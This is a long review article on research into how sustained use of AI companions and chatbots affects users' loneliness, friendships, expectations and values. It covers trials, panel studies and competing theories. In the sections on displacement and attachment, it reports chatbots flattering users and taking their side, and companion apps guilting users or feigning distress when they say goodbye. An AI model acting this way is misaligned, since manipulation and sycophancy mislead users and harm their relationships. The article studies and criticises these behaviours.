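# How long-term use of AI companions changes what people want and how they relate to others: the evidence from studies over time

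## What AI companions are and how change in their users is measured

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some firms build chatbots for this purpose, but more often people start confiding in one made for other work. The conversations can go on for months or years, and researchers have begun to ask whether they make people more or less lonely, lead them to see less of their friends, become hard to stop, or change what people want from others and from life.

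### The kinds of system

Companion apps are the clearest example of AI companions. Replika gives each user a single character, with a name and an avatar, to talk to over time. On Character.AI, users design their own characters or talk to those made by others. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, lists the features that recur in such products, including a name, face or voice, memory that carries over between sessions, replies that mirror and affirm the user's feelings, and open presentation as a friend or partner. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, who spend an average of 80 minutes a day on it, according to its chief executive. That would put the app above Instagram (70 minutes) and just below YouTube (84).

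ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose assistants that some people also use for company. In *AI Companions*, Linthicum (2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". On that view, people can form the same attachments to any chatbot that talks well enough. *AI Companions* grew out of a workshop that Stanford University organised with Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

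The assistants have also grown warmer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They used another AI model to score the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that makes a model seem to want a bond, such as claiming emotions or disclosing things about itself. Scores rose by almost a point a year, though the use of an AI scorer makes the exact rate less certain than the direction.

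Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa answer spoken requests, often through a speaker in the home. Li and colleagues class the ones that can chat as "assistant-first" systems, in which sociability is added to practical tasks. They classify therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured treatment, separately. Trials show that some of these chatbots relieve symptoms in the short term, but that evidence does not apply to open-ended companionship.

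### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of AI companion use run from 4% to 33%, and much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 4% use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), a breakdown of the same survey, reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the figures are 7% and 1%.

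*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), an Elon University survey of US adult internet users in May 2026, gives a figure that looks much higher, 27%. The survey counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, ranging from romantic chat to amusing oneself. Two thirds of these people had used AI for entertainment, and a fifth had turned to it when lonely. That fifth is about 5% of internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%.

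Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain before a trial began. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% of the whole sample did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used a general-purpose assistant, while 5% had used AI designed for companionship. The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had agreed to a month of conversations with an AI, which may have attracted people who already liked the idea. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) also reports a share of 33% among young people, from a survey by the polling firm Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

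The brands people use follow the same pattern as in the British figures. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 8% Character.AI and 6% Alexa Plus, a version of Amazon's voice assistant. Pew found that 35% of US adults own a smart speaker, but that figure doesn't show how many talk to it for company. Only 17% of Elon's companion users had kept up the relationship for three years or more.

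### Four things that can change

Companion use could change a person's habits, expectations, preferences or values, and a study that measures one of these may miss changes in the others. A habit is what a person does. An expectation is what they think other people will or should give them. A preference is what they would choose, given a free choice, and a value is what they think is worth wanting.

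Ruth, an invented user, is a 41-year-old bookkeeper who has just moved to a town where she knows nobody. In January she asks ChatGPT for help with a tax form and then, because it is convenient, for help wording a message to her sister after a quarrel. By March her habits have changed, and she talks to it for half an hour most evenings, at the time when she used to call people. In June an old friend takes two days to answer a message, and then writes mostly about herself. A year earlier Ruth would not have minded, but her expectations have changed too, and she now thinks a friend should reply the same day and ask questions.

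In October a colleague invites Ruth to a quiz night. She is free and likes the colleague, but she stays in with the chatbot because she prefers to. Her preference has changed as well. By December her values have also changed. She used to admire her mother's patience with difficult people, but now she thinks such patience is mostly a waste of a life and that closeness means being understood without effort.

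Habits, preferences and values can change separately. Ruth might have chatted with her companion every evening for a year only because nobody else was free, then stopped the week a friend moved nearby. Her habit would have changed without any change in her preference. Or she might come to prefer the chatbot but wish that she didn't, in which case her preference would have changed to conflict with the values she still holds.

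Each change also needs its own measurement. Chat logs record a habit, but to measure an expectation, a researcher has to ask something like how soon a friend should reply, and ask it again months later. The Elon survey measured preference by asking users whether they would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family. Friends and family were preferred by 59% and AI by 11%, while 27% valued both about equally. The survey doesn't show whether the 11% see less of people than they once did, or whether they are glad to have this preference. Even preference can need more than one measure. Kirk and colleagues measured how much people liked their conversations separately from how much they wanted more of them, because psychologists have found that liking and wanting don't always go together.

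Suppose that over a year Ruth makes many small choices, such as spending an evening with her AI companion or leaving a message unanswered, and finds each one acceptable at the time. Nobody asks her at the start whether she wants the overall change these choices will produce, and when someone shows her in December how she has changed since January, she is dismayed. The central question about this kind of gradual change is whether accepting each step amounts to endorsing the result.

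### What each kind of study can establish

Much of the evidence on AI companions comes from comparing different people at a single time. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, but its researchers could not say why. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonely, or something else may cause both. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research on Character.AI in which confiding in chatbots was associated with feeling worse for some people. The paper behind it, *The Rise of AI Companions* (not the Elon survey of the same name), uses a survey of 1,131 users and 413,509 messages donated by 244 of them. These data show what people type in unusual detail, but the study still compares some users with others, so it has the same problem. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* of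 a Virginia state commission similarly describes growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little evidence that particular design features cause it.

The simplest way to follow people over time is to interview the same users, often a few dozen, every few months. Ruth could explain in June why two days felt like a long wait, and the researcher could compare her account with what she said in January instead of relying on what she remembered in December. Interviews work well for studying expectations and values, which people reveal more in the reasons they give than in questionnaire answers. But interviews cannot show how common Ruth's story is, or what her year would have been like without ChatGPT.

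A panel study gives the same questionnaire to hundreds or thousands of people at intervals while they use whatever they like. Its strength is that it shows the order of events. If loneliness in January predicts heavier chatbot use in April, but use in January does not predict loneliness in April, this supports the idea that lonely people seek companions out. It does not prove that loneliness causes the use, since something else, such as a divorce, could cause both. Li and colleagues also point out that providers keep updating their models, memory features and rules, so a panel member may be describing a different chatbot in autumn than in spring.

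Randomised trials help separate a companion's effects from those of outside events, such as a divorce. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the assignment. Kirk and colleagues took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and extracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this vector, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and came back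 a month later, which gave the researchers a baseline for low exposure. In the four-week trial, 89% of participants stayed to the end, so attrition was modest.

A trial like this can show how a chatbot's warmth affects users over a month. It is weaker evidence about people who choose their own companion and, if Character.AI's figure is right, spend 80 minutes a day with it.

In deactivation experiments, researchers recruit people who already use a system and pay them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes one with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Researchers randomly assigned them to stop for either one day or two weeks. Because both groups took a break, comparing them separates the effect of the break's length from the effects of joining a study and stopping at all. A follow-up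 survey two weeks after the experiment ended can detect effects that outlast the break.

The design gives causal evidence about existing users with established habits, which is hard to get any other way. But anyone who would not give up ChatGPT for $40 a week did not enter the experiment, and those people may be the most attached. Because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, the results concern everyday assistants more than companions. Stopping also does not simply reverse the effects of starting. Two weeks without ChatGPT would show how it now affects Ruth's evenings, but might not change an idea of friendship that took her a year to form.

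### How to read the numbers

Panel studies often report a standardised coefficient. It shows how many standard deviations higher or lower an outcome is, on average, when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other factors in the analysis are held fixed. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of people's scores from the average. The formula is β = b × (s_x / s_y), where b is the raw slope and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the predictor and the outcome. For example, if daily chat time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes and loneliness has one of 10 points, a coefficient of 0.10 means that someone who chats for 30 minutes more per day than an otherwise similar user scores, on average, one point higher on loneliness.

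Cohen's d is a similar measure for two groups, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If one group averages 42 on the loneliness scale and the other 40, with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the lonelier group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

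Every such figure is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how much it could be off by chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated the warmer models 7.40 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 5.35 to 9.45. The whole interval is above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. For helpfulness, the difference was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. That interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no difference. They are also evidence against a large difference in either direction, which reporting only "not significant" would not show.

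Comparing different people can give a different result from following one person over time. People who take many painkillers have more headaches than people who take few, yet a given person's headache usually eases after the pill. Companion use could work the same way: heavy users might be lonelier than light users, while each of them feels better in the weeks when they chat more. A panel study, which measures the same people repeatedly, can separate the two patterns. For a user named Ruth, the analyst subtracts her average use over the year from her use in each month, does the same for her loneliness, and checks whether she is lonelier than usual in the months when she chats more than usual. This removes the influence of anything constant about Ruth, such as her temperament or her childhood, but not of things that change along with her use. If a bad month at work made her both lonelier and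 more inclined to chat, her loneliness would still look like an effect of the chatbot.

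## Three views of what long use does to people

Researchers disagree about what a year like Ruth's does to a person. Some expect the companion to replace her friends and make them seem like hard work. Others expect it to ease her loneliness and give her practice in talking that she can use with people. Still others doubt there is a general answer, because the same chatbot may help one user, harm another and make little difference to a third. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and some argue for two in the same paper.

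### Displacement: companions take time and make people seem costly

A person who spends an hour with a chatbot can't spend that hour with a friend. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that technologies that carry messages between people also take up time, but they connect the user to another person, which a companion doesn't. When Ruth talks to ChatGPT instead of calling her sister, her sister misses the call too. The researchers suggest that if enough people did this, communities would lose some of the contact and trust that hold them together. The study, from Diyi Yang's group at Stanford, followed Character.AI users for about a year.

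The group also argues that people may come to find the give and take of friendship "comparatively effortful or unrewarding" after months with a companion that is available at almost any hour, adapts to its user and needs nothing back. They may then turn to the companion more. Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto University in Finland, who studied Replika users for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), describes the same process in the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. She says that unconditional support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" and that over time people stop reaching out.

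This can happen even if Ruth's friends get no worse. One friend takes two days to answer, as she always has, but Ruth now compares her with a chatbot that answers in seconds. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," the sociologist Sherry Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*.

Chatbots may do some of their harm by relieving loneliness, because that unpleasant feeling pushes people to look for company. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes a related worry, which Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls "emotional offloading". People who take every upset to a chatbot may not learn to deal with one themselves, just as students who let AI write their essays may not learn to think through an argument.

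Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that people need some of the difficulty that companions remove. *In defense of social friction*, her 2026 commentary in *Science*, is about this difficulty, which TechCentral.ie summarises as pushback, criticism and misunderstandings. Suppose Ruth snaps at a colleague and gets a cold reply. The reply hurts, but she learns from it that she went too far, and she has to decide whether to apologise. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. If Ruth describes the same quarrel to a sycophantic AI, it will probably take her side, and she will feel better but learn nothing about her colleague. Perry expects people who get a lot of this distorted feedback to become worse at dealing with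 other people, and thinks they are mostly unaware of the danger.

She also writes, in a passage quoted by Neuroscience News, that solutions are "unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives", because users like the flattery and come back for more. Her commentary accompanied experiments in which flattering advice made people less willing to apologise. The experiments used brief conversations, so her claim about lasting damage to social skill is still a prediction.

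The friction argument also applies only to chatbots that flatter. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments, and her colleagues have found ways to make models less sycophantic. According to Stanford (2026), even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Much of Perry's objection would not apply to a companion that disagreed with Ruth. The arguments about time and effort still would, because the companion would be available at three in the morning and require nothing from her.

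Perry has a separate argument about comfort. People value empathy partly as a sign of how someone will treat them later, according to Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, and the effort behind it is what makes the sign believable. A friend who sits up with Ruth after a bad day has given her some reason to expect help when she is ill. A chatbot's sympathy costs it nothing and gives her no such reason. Turkle, who teaches at MIT, puts this more bluntly. "There is nobody there who cares about you," she told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*

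### Relief and practice: companions comfort people and prepare them for others

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues make the case for companions in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). They define loneliness as a gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. They argue that a perceived lack of support is one of its main sources, and that people are helped most by feeling heard, which means sensing that someone has understood their thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. They cite a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week, for about ten minutes at a time, and loneliness fell. The callers did not need a long shared history with the people they phoned to have this effect. If such attention is enough, a chatbot that makes people feel heard should help too, even though it feels nothing.

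De Freitas and his co-authors considered whether the relief might fade as people noticed the chatbot's limits, but it continued during their week-long experiment. They also stress that companions are cheap and can reach people who live in remote places or have trouble getting about. Turkle objects that many people lack human support because society has stopped paying for it, and that chatbots give everyone an excuse not to face the problem. Her objection is a reason to fund social workers, but it doesn't show that companions fail to comfort the people who use them now.

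Other researchers think companions can also improve how people relate to each other. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) compares chatbots with pets, journals and therapy dolls, which let people safely practise something like social contact. People tend to feel less judged by a machine and to tell it more. They also learn by example, so months with a patient, polite companion could make someone more patient and polite. The Replika users in the paper's survey rated the relationship, on average, as somewhat helpful to their social lives, while people who had never used Replika expected it to be harmful. Some users Aledavood's group interviewed had used a companion to rehearse difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work, before having them.

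Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, propose a mechanism by which habits formed with chatbots could carry over to people. People apply schemas, or sets of expectations and responses, to familiar kinds of situation. Someone who sees a humanlike mind in a chatbot applies the schemas they use for people, so what they practise with the chatbot can affect how they treat people. If this is right, the effect should be strongest in users who find their companion most humanlike, and bad habits should carry over as easily as good ones. Some parents say that their children shout at the family the way they shout at a smart speaker.

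Attachment theory supports the hopeful view by suggesting why companions might lead to more human contact. Psychologists first developed it to explain the bond between infants and their carers. A reliable attachment figure provides a safe haven, where a person goes for comfort, and a secure base, which makes them feel safe enough to explore. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions can provide both. If Ruth's companion is a secure base, she should accept more invitations, because she can turn to it for comfort when an evening goes badly. De Freitas considers the evidence for the secure base the most tentative part of the theory, and says researchers urgently need to study whether companions replace human company.

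De Freitas does not regard attachment to a companion as harmful in itself. He worries about dependence that comes from an app's design, for example when the app responds to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or pretending to be distressed. Users may then stay partly to look after the chatbot, which makes leaving harder. They may also have less care left for other people, so displacement could happen on his account too.

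### Variation: outcomes depend on the user and the circumstances

In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that a person's response to a companion depends on their temperament, what they use the chatbot for, the provider's prices and updates, the surrounding culture and how long they have used it. They therefore do not expect companions to have one typical effect. They imagine two people whose chatbots gently object to a plan. A young woman who uses her chatbot for research, and has had 800 exchanges with it, takes the objection as a useful reality check and trusts the chatbot more. An older, lonely man who is new to companions, and has had only 80 exchanges, takes it as a cold rejection.

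On one view, long use changes the chatbot as well as the user. A chatbot with memory adapts to the user, and the user learns which phrasings get a good response. By the 500th exchange, each is responding to behavior the other has helped shape. Two people who install the same app in January may in effect have different companions by December. If so, differences between users could grow with use, and a ten-minute experiment would miss most of them.

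Large changes in individuals can also produce a small average. If 50 users each become six points less lonely and another 50 become five points lonelier, the average falls by only half a point. Zhang and colleagues estimate that users who are one standard deviation more engaged with their companions score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being because they see less of other people. That figure alone can't show whether nearly everyone changed a little or a few people changed a lot.

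Researchers who stress selection point out that lonely people may be the ones who seek out AI companions. De Freitas and his co-authors raise this problem with earlier research, including a survey that found student users of Replika lonelier than the average student. Selection also occurs when people quit, as did about a quarter of the Character.AI users Zhang and colleagues reached again after a year. If those who quit had found it useless or upsetting, a study of only long-term users would make companions look better than they are.

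Researchers on all sides offer support for the variation view. Guingrich and Graziano say the idea that companions harm social life may be "too simplistic", because users' needs and existing relationships differ so much. Zhang and colleagues doubt that displacement works the same way in everyone, and Aledavood says the effects depend heavily on context.

The view's weakness is that it fits almost any result. Fabes and colleagues list things to measure without saying which users will do badly. The view becomes testable when someone predicts in advance which users those will be, and Yang and colleagues have found a candidate group. In the earlier Character.AI survey that Stanford HAI describes, intense use was associated with low well-being among people with small social networks, while intense users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful did well.

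### What each view predicts

The researchers state some of these predictions themselves, and others follow from their reasons.

| Over months of use | Displacement | Relief and practice | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eases after a chat but rises over time | Eases after each chat, and the relief does not wear off | Changes little on average, falling for some users and rising for others |
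| Time with people | Falls | Holds steady, or rises as users gain confidence | Falls where the companion replaces friends, but not where it supplements them |
| Dependence | Grows as human company shrinks | Attachment is common, but harm comes mainly from manipulative design | Concentrated in some users, such as isolated or anxious people |
| Expectations of others | Other people come to seem slow, demanding and critical | Other people come to seem easier to approach | Depend on what the user wants from the chatbot and how they understand it |

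### Relief today and displacement over a year

Relief and displacement can happen together. Suppose Ruth's loneliness is 40 on a 100-point scale in January, and a chat with her companion lowers it by five points for the evening. Because she feels better, she doesn't call anyone. She gradually sees less of people, and her usual loneliness rises by one point a month. By December it is 51 before a chat and 46 after, so she goes to bed lonelier than she was before she opened the app in January. A researcher who measured her before and after each chat for a week would find the relief but almost certainly miss the rise, which would be about a quarter of a point. De Freitas himself describes the benefit in his earlier experiments as acute relief that did not build up from one session to the next.

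Displacement could happen even while loneliness falls. If loneliness is the gap between the connection people have and the connection they want, it shrinks when they want less. Ruth might see fewer people, stop minding and report that she is less lonely. Her lower score would suggest that the companion had helped, although her preferences had changed in the way Aledavood and Turkle fear. To detect this, a study would have to measure how much company people want as well as how lonely they feel.

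The views do conflict over what people do once they feel better. On the displacement view, comfort from a companion gives people less reason to go out, while on the secure-base view it gives them more courage to. The views also differ on what practice with a companion teaches. Someone too anxious to speak to strangers may gain from rehearsing with a partner that never mocks them. But if the friction argument is right, they will learn only the easy part, because a partner that always approves can't teach them how to take criticism or repair a quarrel. Researchers with different worries do agree that companions should be designed to lead people back to each other. The workshop behind Linthicum's *AI Companions* favoured companions that help people practise connecting with other humans, and ElliQ, a companion robot, already prompts its users to contact their families and friends.

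The sharpest disagreement is over people who have almost nobody. De Freitas and his co-authors think companions could help these people most. Yang's group fears a vicious circle, in which people with few ties turn to companions, see even less of others and become lonelier still. Someone with no friends nearby has little contact for a companion to displace, but it could displace the search for new friends. A question about hours spent with people might not detect that.

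## Whether companion use causes loneliness or lonely people seek companions

People who use AI for company are often lonelier than people who don't, but comparing the two groups can't show whether the loneliness or the use came first. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the main ones last from 15 minutes to four weeks. Evidence covering a whole year comes from people who chose how much to use a chatbot, so it is harder to interpret.

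### Relief after a chat

The best evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from experiments De Freitas and colleagues published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. In the shortest experiment, they randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with Jessie, a talkative companion built on the language model GPT-3, and others chatted with the same program believing it was a person. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without a device, a pet or anyone to talk to. Before and after, everyone answered three questions about loneliness, such as whether they felt left out. The table shows average scores on a 100-point scale.

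| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI companion they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, but its advantage over the control groups varied. It did almost 12 points better than sitting alone, which made people lonelier, but less than 4 points better than YouTube. The groups were also small, with 32 to 58 people in each, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a question about the survey. The question seems to have confused many people, but the results were similar when those who failed it were included.

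De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the effect would last a week. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to an improved Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The control group only reported their loneliness, which took about a minute and a half a day. Averaged over the week, the chatbot users' loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a Cohen's d of 0.20. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. More people quit the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the results held when the researchers included the people who had quit.

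The relief doesn't seem to have carried over from one day to the next. Loneliness fell in both groups during the week, by about 1.4 points a day among people who only filled in the survey and 0.9 among those who chatted. If each chat had left people less lonely the next morning, the chatbot users should have improved faster. The researchers call the reductions "momentary" in the published abstract.

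Another experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes. A formal assistant that discussed any topic without showing emotion lowered it by 2.1 points. The control chatbot, which could only do arithmetic, convert units and help with grammar, had no detectable effect. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 for Jessie, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the control. These ratings explained more of the difference in relief than ratings of the chatbot's competence did. But people gave their ratings after the chat, so those whose mood had improved may have judged the chatbot more kindly.

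People who are asked how lonely they are and then given a friendly chatbot may also guess what result the researchers hope for. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran another experiment and asked about loneliness only at the end. People who had talked to Jessie still scored about 11 points lower on loneliness than people who had used the control chatbot (25.6 versus 36.9).

### Two or three weeks of daily use

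Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and her colleagues ran a longer and more demanding test, which compared a chatbot with a human stranger. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to three groups for two weeks. One group texted every day with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another group texted with a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. The control group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All the students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

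Only the students who texted another person became significantly less lonely. Over two weeks, their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in both the chatbot group and the group that wrote a daily sentence about themselves in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students did, however, report fewer negative feelings after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal.

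The human partners did better even though Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. The students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving it makes them feel that they matter. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the people in the human group exchanged contact details when the experiment ended.

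De Freitas and his co-authors found that talking to a stranger and talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness equally well after 15 minutes, while Li's group at UBC found that the stranger helped more after two weeks. Both results could hold if a single conversation brings similar relief either way, but only conversations with a person can grow into a relationship. Li's comparison has a flaw, because the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Most of the students in the study also weren't very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

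In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or to play word games such as Wordle. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and the researchers checked time-stamped screenshots to confirm it. The games closely matched the chatbot in many ways, since both involve typing alone on a device, something new each day and small rewards. Among the 155 people who finished, Replika had no significant average effect on loneliness or on social health, an 18-question measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and daily lives. The two groups also did not differ in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

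With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit or harm within three weeks, but it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in De Freitas's week-long experiment.

The Replika users differed from the players in one way. After one week and again after two, they reported a stronger desire for company, averaging about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the earlier gap as a wish to connect with other people, which would support the idea that companions encourage human contact. But participants reported only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", not whom they wanted it from, so the chats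 may just as well have made them want more of Replika.

Users who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. People who wanted company at the start were more likely to see it this way, but people who scored high on loneliness were not. This pattern fits the researchers' theory that habits carry over from chatbots that people treat as having minds. But the users who found Replika most humanlike scored no differently on social health itself. Word-game players who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported larger social effects from them, so some of the link may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

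The most psychologically vulnerable users in the trial did not report larger effects than the rest. But few participants seem to have been people who would seek out a companion. Of those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, only 22% of the Replika group had used it again after the trial, while 62% of the players had gone on playing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation assigned, although people who chatted for longer were lonelier. Participants chose how long to chat, so this result does not show whether chatting for longer made people lonelier or lonelier people chatted for longer.

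### A year of ordinary use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed people for a year while they used whatever chatbots they liked. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, sent four months apart. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. It also asked how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people, and included a broader measure of social connection. At each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use, and the average amount of use did not change significantly over the year.

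Researchers can use a cross-lagged analysis to ask which change comes first in data like these. The difficulty is that people who are lonely in January tend to be lonely in May, whatever they do in between. If Ruth is lonely and chats a lot in both months, her chatting in January will seem to predict her loneliness in May even if it had no effect. So the analysis takes people who were equally lonely in January and asks whether those who chatted more were lonelier by May. It also takes people who chatted equally in January and asks whether the lonelier ones chatted more by May. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations:

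loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January + error

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × loneliness in January + error

Here a and c measure how much loneliness and chatbot use persist from one survey to the next. The method is called cross-lagged because b and d link each variable to the other four months later. If lonely people seek out chatbots, d should be above zero. If chatbot use makes people lonelier, b should be above zero, and both can be true.

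Suppose the standardised b is 0.05 and loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ruth and her neighbour are equally lonely in January, but Ruth's chatbot use is one standard deviation higher. The analysis then predicts that Ruth will be half a point lonelier than her neighbour in May. With three or more surveys, a researcher can also compare Ruth with her own average.

When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with the single question about emotional isolation, they found that people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use felt more isolated at the next survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. When they used the broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected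 afterwards. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports Dunn's explanation for the difference. She thinks people's general sense of connection is part of a stable self-image that a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. If she is right, the single question detected a real effect that the broader measure changed too slowly to show.

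Measurement error could produce the same difference. A single question gives only a rough idea of how isolated someone feels. Two people who choose the same answer in January may not be equally isolated, and the more isolated of them will probably chat more. If she is still more isolated in May, the difference will look like an effect of her chatbot use, even though it existed all along. Broader measures usually leave less room for this mistake, and the effect of chatbot use was not significant on the broader measure.

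A cross-lagged analysis also can't rule out a cause that affects chatbot use sooner than it affects loneliness. Suppose Ruth learns in March that her closest friend will move abroad in June. She starts talking to the chatbot about it that night, but she is loneliest in July. Her chatbot use increased before her loneliness did, although the friend's move caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups, relocations and becoming a parent, and found that these did not lead to greater chatbot use. This makes some outside causes less likely, but their questions did not cover a friend's departure or trouble at work.

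The survey questions each covered four months, so they can't show whether Ruth's chatting or her isolation came first within that period. An effect that built up and faded within a few weeks would also be hard to detect. Only 979 of the 2,149 people answered all four surveys, so the results could be biased if people who dropped out changed differently from those who stayed.

Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they searched the data for patterns instead of testing predictions fixed in advance. Folk says the results suggest a feedback loop but warns against calling them a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be raising both loneliness and chatbot use.

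### What chat records add to a survey

Folk and Dunn relied on people's own reports of how they used chatbots, which can be badly incomplete. The clearest evidence of this comes from the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), the authors' own version of that article, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combined the survey with messages that about a fifth of the users donated. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the site. But 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 93% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that an AI classifier counted as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, in which a romance may be part of a story. Even so, asking people only why they use a chatbot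 will miss much of what they do with it.

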